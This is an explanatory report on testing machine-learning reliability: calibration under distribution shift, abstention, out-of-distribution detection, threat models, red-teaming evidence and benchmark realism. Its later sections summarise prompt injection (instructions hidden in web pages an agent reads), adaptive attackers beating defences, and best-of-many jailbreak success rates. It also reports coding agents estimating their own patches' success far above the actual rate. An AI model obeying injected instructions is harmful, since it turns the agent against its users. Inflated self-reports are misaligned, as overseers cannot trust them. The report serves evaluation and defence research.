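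Each party could instead publish its sampling rule before anyone runs the model. A hospital might commit to using every patient it scans in March, with a second doctor checking the diagnoses. Critics could then repeat the procedure in April, or at another hospital.

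## Whether confidence scores and warnings hold up on natural data

A model that makes mistakes can still be useful if its users can tell which answers to doubt. Many classifiers and language models give a confidence with each answer, and some systems also warn users about unusual inputs. Reliability in this sense consists of three abilities:

- Calibration: the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.
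- Selective answering: the system declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong.
- Detection of unfamiliar inputs: the system flags inputs unlike those it was built for.

In *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023) scored over 500 models on accuracy, calibration, detection of unfamiliar inputs and two kinds of robustness. The scores were largely independent of one another, so a developer has to test each property separately.

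### Expected calibration error

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, each with 90% confidence.

| | Stated confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean test | 90% | 900 | 90% | 0 points |
| In use | 90% | 780 | 78% | 12 points |

A user who sees only the confidence has no sign that anything has changed.

When confidence varies between answers, researchers usually sort the answers into bins, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

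ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, n is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. If 600 answers have 95% confidence and 90% accuracy, and the other 400 have 60% confidence and 65% accuracy, the ECE is 5 points. Average confidence (81%) and average accuracy (80%) differ by only one point because the model's overconfidence in the first bin mostly cancels its underconfidence in the second.

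The ECE depends on how the researcher draws the bins, and a low value doesn't make the confidence useful. A model that is right 78% of the time and gives every answer 78% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the mistakes. Many studies therefore also report the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. In the example of 1,000 answers, the score rises from 0.090 to 0.186. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

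### Temperature scaling

The standard way to correct a classifier's confidence is temperature scaling, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found surprisingly effective. It works as follows:

1. Take a trained network and a validation set, which is a set of labelled examples that the network did not train on.
2. For each example, record the network's logits, the raw scores z₁, …, z_K that it gives to the K possible classes.
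3. Divide all the logits by one positive number T, the temperature, and convert them to probabilities with the softmax function: pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).
4. Choose the T that minimises the average of −ln(probability of the correct label) over the validation set.
5. Use this T for every later input.

A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Dividing all the class scores by the same temperature doesn't change which class scores highest, so accuracy stays the same. For one large network on ImageNet, temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 5.5 to 1.9 points. Guo and colleagues assume that the validation and test data come from the same distribution.

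The 1,000 answers show what happens when that assumption fails. If there are two classes and their logits always differ by 2.2, the model's confidence is always 90%. This matches the model's accuracy on the clean data, so the best temperature there is 1. In use, the best temperature is about 1.74, which lowers the confidence to 78%. The developer could not have found that value from the clean validation set.

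Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, made the first large comparison of confidence methods under distribution shift. They distorted images in 16 ways at five strengths, and replaced categories in advertising data with random ones. Temperature scaling worked well on clean data and under small shifts, but its expected calibration error rose significantly as the distortions grew stronger. On the advertising data, it gave worse Brier scores than no correction.

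Ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starting points, did best on most measures. About five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network did not help in the same way, so the advantage did not come from size alone. But most of these shifts were synthetic, and the methods might have ranked differently on natural ones.

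### Calibration under natural shifts

The benefit of ensembles carries over to natural shifts. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks. The shifts included mammograms from different scanners, tissue images with different staining, and wildlife photos from cameras in new places. Ensembles were better calibrated than single models whichever correction the researchers used. Models that started from a foundation model were also better calibrated than those trained from scratch.

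Energy-based calibration, a more specialised method that chooses a separate temperature for each input, had performed best on synthetic corruptions but kept less of its advantage on natural data. Unlike ordinary temperature scaling, it also uses pictures unrelated to the task, in this case photographs of textures. When Roschewitz and colleagues added the same photographs to the validation set for ordinary temperature scaling, the simpler method did at least as well, so much of the apparent benefit of energy-based calibration had come from the extra pictures.

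Photographs of textures probably help a model read mammograms because they have no correct label among the model's classes, so fitting to them makes the model less confident in general. Lower confidence suits shifted data, where accuracy is lower, but on several datasets it made calibration on clean data worse. For ensembles, adding the textures often made calibration worse on shifted data too. The benefit of AugMix, one of the altered-picture methods, also depended on the shift. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), training with AugMix gave good calibration on synthetic corruptions but poor calibration on the natural shifts in WILDS.

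Newer image models can instead be underconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found this in ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on those pictures from 9.4 to 1.6 points, but increased it on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an older network had misclassified.

For example, a model might be right on 86% of clean pictures but have an average confidence of 77%. A temperature below 1 would raise its average confidence to 86%. If accuracy falls to 77% on harder pictures and confidence hardly changes, the uncorrected model happens to be well calibrated there, while the corrected one is overconfident by about nine points.

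ImageNet-A is an extreme test, and the results on ImageNetV2 were less clear-cut. Correction still helped ConvNeXt on those newly collected photographs but made EVA worse. Hekler and colleagues also adapted some of the designs to four kinds of medical image. On these images, models with more classification errors had larger calibration errors, as in older research. Temperature scaling helped less on three of the four kinds than it had on ImageNet. A hospital therefore can't infer from ImageNet results whether a model will be too confident or too cautious on its own scans.

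### Confidence in language models

A language model can state its confidence in words, so researchers can test that confidence without access to the model's logits. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% gets an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, although it was one of the newest.

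ffrench-Constant and colleagues also emphasise that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. This is weak evidence, because its Brier score and that of the top model, Claude Opus 4.6, both round to 0.103. The questions are also far from ordinary use. One asks for the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book, and another for the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

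Coding agents, which edit files and run commands to complete a task, offer a more realistic test. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to existing software projects. After one agent wrote a patch, a second agent running on the same model inspected it and estimated the probability that it worked.

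| Model | Estimated success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found GPT-5.1 overconfident on all five agent benchmarks, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 24 and 66 points. Later models may not show the same gaps, because an agent that states the same confidence but succeeds more often is less overconfident.

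The form of a conversation also affects calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers that appeared to come from the user. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026), the expected calibration error of one baseline method on trivia questions rose from 6.4 points on the first turn of a conversation to 26.4 on the second. Testing a chatbot on single questions outside a chat can therefore make it seem better calibrated than it is in use.

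Confidence corrections for language models have limits similar to those for image classifiers. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that temperature scaling removed only part of the overconfidence under distribution shift. Some developers instead train a small separate model to predict whether an answer is right. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) reports that the gains from this approach did not consistently carry over to code and factual questions outside the training domain.

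### Declining to answer

A system that answers selectively usually declines when its confidence is below a threshold. How well this works depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and calibration doesn't guarantee good separation. For example, suppose two hypothetical models are each right on 780 of 1,000 questions. Model A gives every answer 78% confidence. Model B gives 600 answers 96% confidence and gets 576 of them right, and gives the other 400 answers 51% confidence and gets 204 right. Both have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. With a threshold of 80%, Model B answers 600 questions and makes 24 mistakes. Model A has the same confidence in every answer, so any threshold makes it answer either all 1,000 questions, with 220 mistakes, or none.

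Researchers often measure this separation with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUROC was 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates of its own patches. Kaddour and colleagues reduced the ECE of these estimates to 1 point with Platt scaling, which is similar to temperature scaling but has one more adjustable number. But Platt scaling keeps the patches in the same order of confidence, so the corrected estimates were no better for distinguishing which patches would fail.

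Asking the second agent to look for bugs before estimating success lowered the share of failing patches that received at least 70% confidence from 72% to 45% across the three models. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on failing patches than on working ones, though with 100 tasks this difference could be chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, confidence fell by about the same amount on both.

The separation can also disappear on harder questions. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.5, which is chance level, on much harder biomedical questions. No threshold helps in that case, so a developer needs a different signal, such as a check against medical sources.

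Language models can also decline to answer by saying they don't know or by asking for missing information. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as asked. One question asks how much medicine to give a dog, and states the dose in milligrams per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Larger models were hardly better at declining than smaller ones. Additional training for step-by-step reasoning made models decline 24% less often on average, even when their written reasoning expressed doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but often don't decline when it isn't.

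The models in *AbstentionBench*, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old. Its questions also vary in realism. Some are search queries, but the researchers made three of the 20 datasets by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. People are more likely to leave out one fact than the whole problem, so a model that notices these deletions could still fail to notice that a single fact, such as a dog's weight, is missing.

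### Unfamiliar inputs and paired datasets

If a classifier that recognises 1,000 kinds of object receives a picture of something else, none of its labels is right, and a detector should flag the picture. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection and usually test it by pairing two datasets. For example, they use ImageNet's test pictures as the familiar inputs and pictures of different classes from another collection as the unfamiliar ones. The detector gives each picture a familiarity score, which may be the classifier's confidence. The researchers set a threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar pictures and report the miss rate, the share of unfamiliar pictures that the detector also accepts.

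Two image collections can differ in more than the objects they show. If one contains photographs of birds and the other contains house numbers cropped from street views, a detector can separate them by background, sharpness or colour. It may then have a low miss rate on the test but still accept an unknown object photographed in a familiar setting.

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this with Waterbirds, a synthetic set of pictures of birds on land or water backgrounds. In one version, 70% of the training birds had the matching background. The unfamiliar pictures were either land and water scenes without the birds or pictures from three unrelated collections.

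| Detector | Miss rate, same backgrounds | Miss rate, unrelated collections |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score (from the logits) | 74.2% | 37.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance (from internal features) | 69.4% | 0.8% |

A developer who tested the Mahalanobis detector only on the unrelated collections would think the problem solved.

The spurious correlation between background and bird, to which Ming and colleagues attribute the failures, explains only part of them. When they trained on data in which the background gave no information about the bird, the energy score still missed about 60% of the scenes with the same backgrounds, compared with about 19% of the unrelated pictures. Sharing a background with the training data makes an unfamiliar picture hard to detect even without a spurious correlation.

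Paired datasets can also make detectors look worse than they are, because the "unfamiliar" set may contain familiar objects. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random pictures from each of the usual test sets for ImageNet. In the sets from Places and Species, 59.5% and 57.0% of the clear cases showed an object from one of ImageNet's classes. Some classes overlapped, such as "hayfield" and ImageNet's "hay". Other pictures included a familiar object by accident, such as a zebra in a collection of striped textures. These errors penalise better models. In a picture of a flying fox, a strong model recognised the oranges in the background. The test counted this as a mistake, but credited a weaker model that recognised nothing with detecting an unfamiliar picture.

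Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore built NINCO, a set of 5,879 pictures that they checked one by one. They also made simple artificial images that imitate problems such as a camera failure. Many detectors did poorly on these, particularly some that did well on natural photographs, so artificial checks are still needed alongside a realistic test set.

NINCO's pictures still come from different collections than ImageNet's. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, avoided this by looking for unfamiliar objects among ImageNet's own test pictures. They started with 2,597 pictures that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any class, and found 655 that clearly show something outside the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which ImageNet's makers had labelled "electric ray". Every combination of model and detector missed at least 51% of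 these pictures. For the best detectors on ImageNet-trained classifiers, the miss rate was 3.8 times that on NINCO.

All 655 pictures had already misled human labellers, and more than half show a close relative of the class on the label, such as another breed or species. Like ImageNet-A, the set selects for difficulty, so its miss rate doesn't apply to ordinary unfamiliar pictures. Nor does the miss rate show that detectors owed most of their success on NINCO to differences between the collections.

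### A known disease on a new machine

Suppose a hospital replaces its scanner, and the next patient has pneumonia, which the hospital's model learned to recognise from the old scanner's images. Under the definition that Bitterwolf and colleagues use, a warning would be a false alarm, because the scan shows a class the model was trained on. But the scan also counts as distribution shift because it comes from a new machine, and under that definition a detector should flag it. Ovadia and colleagues say that a model's confidence should fall as its accuracy falls when the correct label is one it can predict, and that the model should be very uncertain when it isn't.

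The hospital has to decide what the warning is for.

| Purpose of the warning | Known disease, new machine, model right | Known disease, new machine, model wrong | Unknown disease, old machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent wrong diagnoses | Answer | Warn | Warn |
| Find diseases the model doesn't cover | Answer | Answer | Warn |
| Notice changes in equipment | Warn | Warn | No warning |

Each purpose needs its own test. To check whether warnings prevent wrong diagnoses, the hospital should measure how many scans from the new machine the model still diagnoses and how many of those diagnoses are wrong. To check whether a detector finds diseases the model doesn't cover, the hospital needs scans of both covered and uncovered diseases from the same machine. Otherwise the detector could succeed by recognising the scanner. An alarm for equipment changes should go off soon after the machine changes,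 even if the model's accuracy hasn't fallen.

Most detectors serve none of these purposes exactly. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that common methods confuse unfamiliarity with uncertainty or with distance from the training data in the network's internal features. For example, a scan on the borderline between two known diseases is uncertain but familiar, while a new disease that resembles pneumonia can get a confident wrong answer. Larger models and more data did not remove the problem.

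For the pneumonia patient, the system should give a diagnosis only if the hospital has evidence that the model works on the new machine. Until then, an equipment alarm can prompt staff to have a doctor read every scan, and those readings also provide labels. With 300 labelled scans and an accuracy of 78%, the margin of error is just under five points, which is small enough to detect a 12-point gap between confidence and accuracy. The hospital can then fit a new temperature on scans from the new machine and check calibration for each patient group.

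## Simulated attacks and real attackers

The shifts described so far happen without anyone trying to make the model fail. Spammers, fraudsters and people seeking dangerous advice from a chatbot look for inputs that the model handles badly, and change tactics when those inputs stop working. Developers simulate such attacks, and the results depend on what the developers assume about the attacker.

### Threat models

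A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, what they know about the system, and what access they have to it. For example, an attacker may want to get a phishing page past a filter, know nothing about the filter's design, and only be able to publish pages and see which ones get blocked. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) adds the costs to both the attacker and the defender. An attacker with unlimited resources can defeat any system, so a defence works by making an attack cost more than it brings in.

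Papers often just call an attacker who knows everything "white-box" and one who knows nothing "black-box". Apruzzese and colleagues found that papers use these terms inconsistently. For example, a white-box attacker knows the training data in one paper but not in another.

The terms also tend to cover only the model, not the system around it. Facebook's defence against spam has four layers, which look in turn for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, unusual behaviour and forbidden content. The deep learning models that papers usually attack are used mostly in the last layer. A researcher who fools a copy of such a model after thousands of automated attempts has not had to get past the first layer, which is meant to stop them.

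### Whether failures exist and how often they occur

A worst-case test checks whether any input within stated limits makes the system fail. A representative test estimates how often the system fails on the inputs it will receive in use.

Suppose chatbot K gives a harmful answer to one ordinary request in 1,000, and chatbot L to one in a million. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) converts such rates into a number of incidents:

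expected failures = number of requests × failure rate

Suppose that over 10 million ordinary requests, system K fails about 10,000 times and system L about 10 times. A worst-case test would show that both can fail, but it would not measure this thousandfold difference. Now suppose that a trick makes L fail nine times in ten, and that no comparable trick works on K. If people share the trick online and use it 20,000 times, L fails another 18,000 times. Nobody could have predicted those failures from a sample of last month's ordinary requests, because the number of attacks depends on what attackers learn and decide to do. An average failure rate also doesn't show how much damage each failure does. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that a system can perform very well on average and still have rare failures that do great damage.

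A successful attack proves that a failure exists, but an unsuccessful one proves much less, because a different attack might still find a failure. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) builds this limit into its definitions. Worst-case tests can be useful even where nobody expects an attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car's vision system, which has to cope with rare conditions. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) describes a middle course, which is to estimate the chance that a small random disturbance causes an error. This method suits accidental disturbances, such as a dirty lens, better than deliberate attacks.

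Published success rates often mix the two kinds of test. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a comparison in which one method of attacking a language model succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and another on 31%. The first method's score came from the best of 392 answers to each request, and the second's from a single answer. If one attempt succeeds 1% of the time, at least one of 392 independent attempts will succeed about 98% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98).

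Chouldechova and colleagues also gave an older model, Llama 2 7B, 160 unaltered requests 50 times each, with settings that made its answers vary. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. An earlier study, which used a different judge, had reported 31% for single answers. Which figure matters depends on whether the threat model assumes an attacker who asks once or one who keeps asking.

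### Attacks in papers and attacks in use

Attacks in research papers often use gradients, which show how small changes to an input would alter the model's output. Apruzzese and colleagues looked for evidence that criminals use gradients too. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures, and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

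The researchers then examined the logs of a security company's phishing detector, which analyses pictures of web pages. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages connected with the 40 most commonly imitated sites. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these pages before finding 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the detector. Those 100 used simple visual changes, such as blurred or missing logos, of a kind phishers have used for decades. The other 4,500 or so reflected ordinary distribution shift, meaning that they differed from the training data for reasons such as a company's new logo.

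This evidence leaves out pages that fool the detector completely, because the detector confidently labels them harmless and they never join the uncertain cases. The researchers also picked the 100 pages by eye, so they would have missed changes too small to see. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the work in 2023, their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)".

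*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses. Basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. The most effective attacks often combined several weaknesses across the whole system. This is evidence about which attacks would work, but not about which ones criminals choose.

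Attacks that succeed in papers can also be much less effective against real systems. Recent studies had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries to an image classifier, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found such attacks less effective against commercial cloud services and attributes the difference to common mistakes in the research. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only 20% of the papers experimented on real systems, while 63% tested on images and just 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion.

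The number of queries is also a poor measure of the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past seven detectors, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. But the winners were two people who finished on day 42, while the third-placed team was one person who finished on day 12. Days don't measure effort exactly either, because the winners spent part of that time waiting to see how others did.

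In *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) examined eight cases that people call "real-world" attacks, most of them from a public list kept by the research organisation MITRE. Three were academic experiments, and three were weaknesses that outsiders had reported to the company concerned, without clear evidence of criminal use. The seventh was a 2011 dispute in which Google accused Microsoft of copying its search results, which would have required no attack on a model.

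Only the eighth case was plainly a crime. Fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a Chinese tax office's face recognition, and took $77 million. Raff and colleagues think registering people in person and giving them a digital key would have been a better defence than a more robust model.

Eight public cases can't show how common attacks are, since victims have reasons to keep quiet. Raff and colleagues also left out attacks that relied only on human effort, such as when Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), a survey of 271 practitioners, found that all six attack types it covered were relevant in practice, although research papers often assume more access than an attacker would have.

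### Preparing for attacks nobody has used

Defenders must also anticipate attacks that nobody has yet used. Attackers choose easy methods because they work, and once a defender blocks those, the next easiest becomes the best choice. Raff and colleagues accept this, and expect that if a company improves only its ordinary security, attacks on the model itself will eventually take the least effort. Past attacks reflect the defences of the time and the effort each method then took, and a tool that automates a laborious method can quickly make it easy.

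In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) shows that several leading defences stopped most attacks from a fixed benchmark, but success rates reached as much as 50% when an automated attacker could observe the outcomes and revise its attempts. That figure comes from the most successful attack on each defence, and a real service might block somebody who keeps trying, so it doesn't predict how often real attacks would succeed. Still, a good result on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of protection against an attacker who learns.

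Preparing for every conceivable attack would be expensive, and robust models can be worse at their ordinary work, as adversarially trained image models were. Raff and colleagues calculate when the exchange is worth it. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that a robust model gives up. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model is wrong on attacks no more often than on other inputs. If all mistakes cost the same, the two models break even when

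z = p × A

If a standard model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, a robust model can lose up to 0.95 points of accuracy and still match it overall, so it needs an accuracy of at least 94.05%. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the robust model can lose about 8.7 points. Neither figure includes the extra cost of training.

The weak point is p, because the observed share is zero for an attack nobody has used, but could rise within days of somebody publishing a method. Raff and colleagues advise governments, banks and companies whose models go into other firms' products to prepare early, because a successful attack on them would be so valuable.

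### Benchmarks of harmful prompts

Developers often test a chatbot with a fixed list of harmful requests and count how many it answers. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) examined how closely such lists resemble what people type. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company.

The comparison used two well-known benchmarks, AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400 prompts), and 9,089 opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public log of chatbot conversations. One measure of similarity compared the words, and the other compared numerical summaries of meaning from a small language model.

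| Similarity (higher means more alike) | By words | By meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Among benchmark prompts | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Between benchmark prompts and chats | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Benchmark prompts were thus more than three times as similar to one another as to the chats. This is unsurprising, since requests on a few subjects will differ from a mixture of homework, recipes and computer code. Kaur also concedes that ordinary chats are not attacks. A benchmark could differ from everyday use and still resemble real attacks, as its designers intend. Checking this would take a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one.

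Some benchmark prompts meant to elicit harmful answers are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' rules. One asks how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A chatbot that sensibly answers the harmless requests gets a worse safety score.

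The judge, usually another language model, adds errors of its own. If α is the true share of harmful answers, then on average

measured share = (share of harmful answers caught) × α + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged) × (1 − α)

Suppose two chatbots each give harmful answers half the time. If the judge flags 90% of the first chatbot's harmful answers and 30% of its harmless ones, the measured share of harmful answers is 60%. If it flags 76% of the second chatbot's harmful answers and 16% of its harmless ones, the measured share is 46%. The second chatbot looks safer, even though the judge is right 80% of the time on both.

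### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a chatbot gives no harmful answer to any of n prompts. Kaur weighs two hypotheses about its harm rate, a worse one, p_u, and a better one, p_s. If the prompts are independent, a chatbot with harm rate p gives n clean answers with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By Bayes' theorem, the clean result multiplies the odds of the worse hypothesis by the likelihood ratio:

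Λ = (1 − p_u)ⁿ / (1 − p_s)ⁿ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]ⁿ

A single clean answer is almost no evidence that the harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1%, because it multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. A run of 138 clean answers has a probability of about 25% if the rate is 1% and about 50% if it is 0.5%, so it halves the odds. Someone who began with even odds should still give the 1% rate a probability of one in three.

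Setting Λ to ½ and solving for n gives

n = ln(½) / ln[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)] ≈ 0.69 / (p_u − p_s)

A harm that is ten times rarer therefore takes about ten times as many prompts.

| Harm rates compared | Clean prompts that halve the odds | Clean prompts that cut the odds to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 13,862 | 46,049 |
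| 0.001% and 0.0005% | 138,629 | 460,514 |

The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. AdvBench has 520. If a model gives no harmful answers to those 520, that is good evidence against a harm rate of 1%, but it barely helps distinguish a rate of 0.01% from one of 0.005%, because it multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 0.97. The result supports an upper limit of 0.57% on the harm rate, with 95% confidence. At that limit, a million similar requests would produce about 5,700 harmful answers.

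By the same arithmetic, a single harmful answer can be evidence that a chatbot has the lower of two possible harm rates. AdvBench should produce about five harmful answers at a rate of 1%, and between two and three at 0.5%. Getting only one multiplies the odds of the higher rate by about 0.15. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, one harmful answer multiplies those odds by 1.54, which makes the higher rate more likely than before. Whatever the rate, a harmful answer that testers can reproduce proves that the chatbot can give it, however many clean answers it also gives.

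Real benchmarks carry less information than their size suggests, because many prompts are rewordings of one another. If prompts come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large, and 520 prompts provide roughly as much information as 274 independent ones. The calculation also covers only prompts like those in the test. If attackers use a kind of request that the benchmark lacks, a clean result gives no upper bound on how often they succeed. Forecasts from real chats can cover ordinary use better, but they have the same problem with new attacks.

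Skilled attackers can provide more evidence with far fewer trials. Suppose a red team's campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of their previous value (0.1/0.9). If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, a failure lowers the odds only to 0.67 of their previous value (0.1/0.15). A hundred attempts that build on one another count as one trial, since they are not independent. To judge how much evidence a failed campaign provides, a developer has to estimate both success rates, starting with a model known to be unsafe. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them.

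## Benchmark questions and what people ask language models

Most people use language models to get help with problems such as a faulty program or a bad headache, not to attack the models. Developers use benchmarks of coding and medical knowledge to show how well a model can provide this help. Ordinary use differs from these benchmarks in three ways. Requests are often shorter and vaguer than benchmark questions. The person and the model may exchange several messages, whereas most benchmarks score a single reply. Finally, a score for the reply does not measure the outcome that matters, such as whether a patient gets to hospital in time.

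### Incomplete requests for code

SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro take most of their tasks from issues on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. An issue is a bug report or a request for a new feature. A model solves a task if its code changes pass a set of tests. Issues on well-known projects tend to be long and thorough, but someone working with a coding agent may type only that the program crashes on empty input.

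Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, measured how much this difference matters. They started with SWE-chat, a public collection of more than 6,000 sessions between developers and coding agents. They took the first request from each session and kept the 718 that the user had written and that asked for work on code. GPT-5.4 then sorted the contents of these requests and of 1,229 benchmark tasks into categories. For bug reports, the categories were the problem, the desired behaviour, steps to reproduce the bug, details of the software environment, and additional information. For feature requests, they were the feature, the motivation for it, and additional information.

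In 88% of the real requests, the user gave only the problem or feature, sometimes with an extra such as a link. Only 7% of the benchmark tasks were limited to this. Casual language was used in 87% of the real requests, while 94% of the benchmark tasks used formal language.

Kim and colleagues then made realistic versions of the benchmark tasks:

1. They selected the tasks whose descriptions contained every category of information.
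2. They assigned each sentence of a description to a category without rewording it.
3. They removed categories until the mix matched that of the real requests.
4. GPT-5.4 reworded what was left in a casual style, keeping code and error messages unchanged.

After quality checks, 381 tasks remained. Both versions of a task had the same code and tests, so only the request differed. Seven models attempted each version of every task three times.

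| Model | Original requests | Realistic requests | Points lost | Share of original score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | 8.0 | 15% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | 6.6 | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | 8.0 | 16% |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | 5.1 | 10% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | 7.7 | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | 5.4 | 13% |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | 4.0 | 12% |

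The seven models lost 6.4 points on average. Stronger models tended to lose more points because all seven lost a roughly similar share of their original score. The average share was 13.6%, which would be 7.3 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 4.6 for MiniMax M3. The pattern is loose, though, since MiMo V2.5 Pro lost fewer points than the weaker MiMo V2.5.

MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash, while the other models kept their order. Its lead over Qwen is only half a point, which is smaller than the variation between runs in either model's score. Kim and colleagues report a statistically significant change of 3.7 points in the gap between these two models, but the scores in the table give a change of 1.5. The models differ more clearly in price, since they did about equally well on realistic requests but MiMo cost 6.5 cents per task and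 Qwen cost 16.1.

Missing information caused most of the loss. Rewording a complete request in a casual style made little difference. For bug fixes, removing the description of the desired behaviour lowered the success rate of four models by 8.0 points on average. Removing the steps to reproduce the bug, the software environment and the additional information together lowered it by only 1.8 points. For new features, removing the motivation lowered the success rate by 3.4 points.

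The drop is also harder to interpret because the desired behaviour is important. If a user reports only a crash on empty input, one agent might make the program return an empty result and another might show an error message. Either could satisfy the user, but the tests may accept only one. In an ordinary session, the agent could ask which behaviour the user wants, or the user could correct the result afterwards. *RealSWE* allows only one request, so it measures how well an agent guesses, and the drop could be smaller in a conversation.

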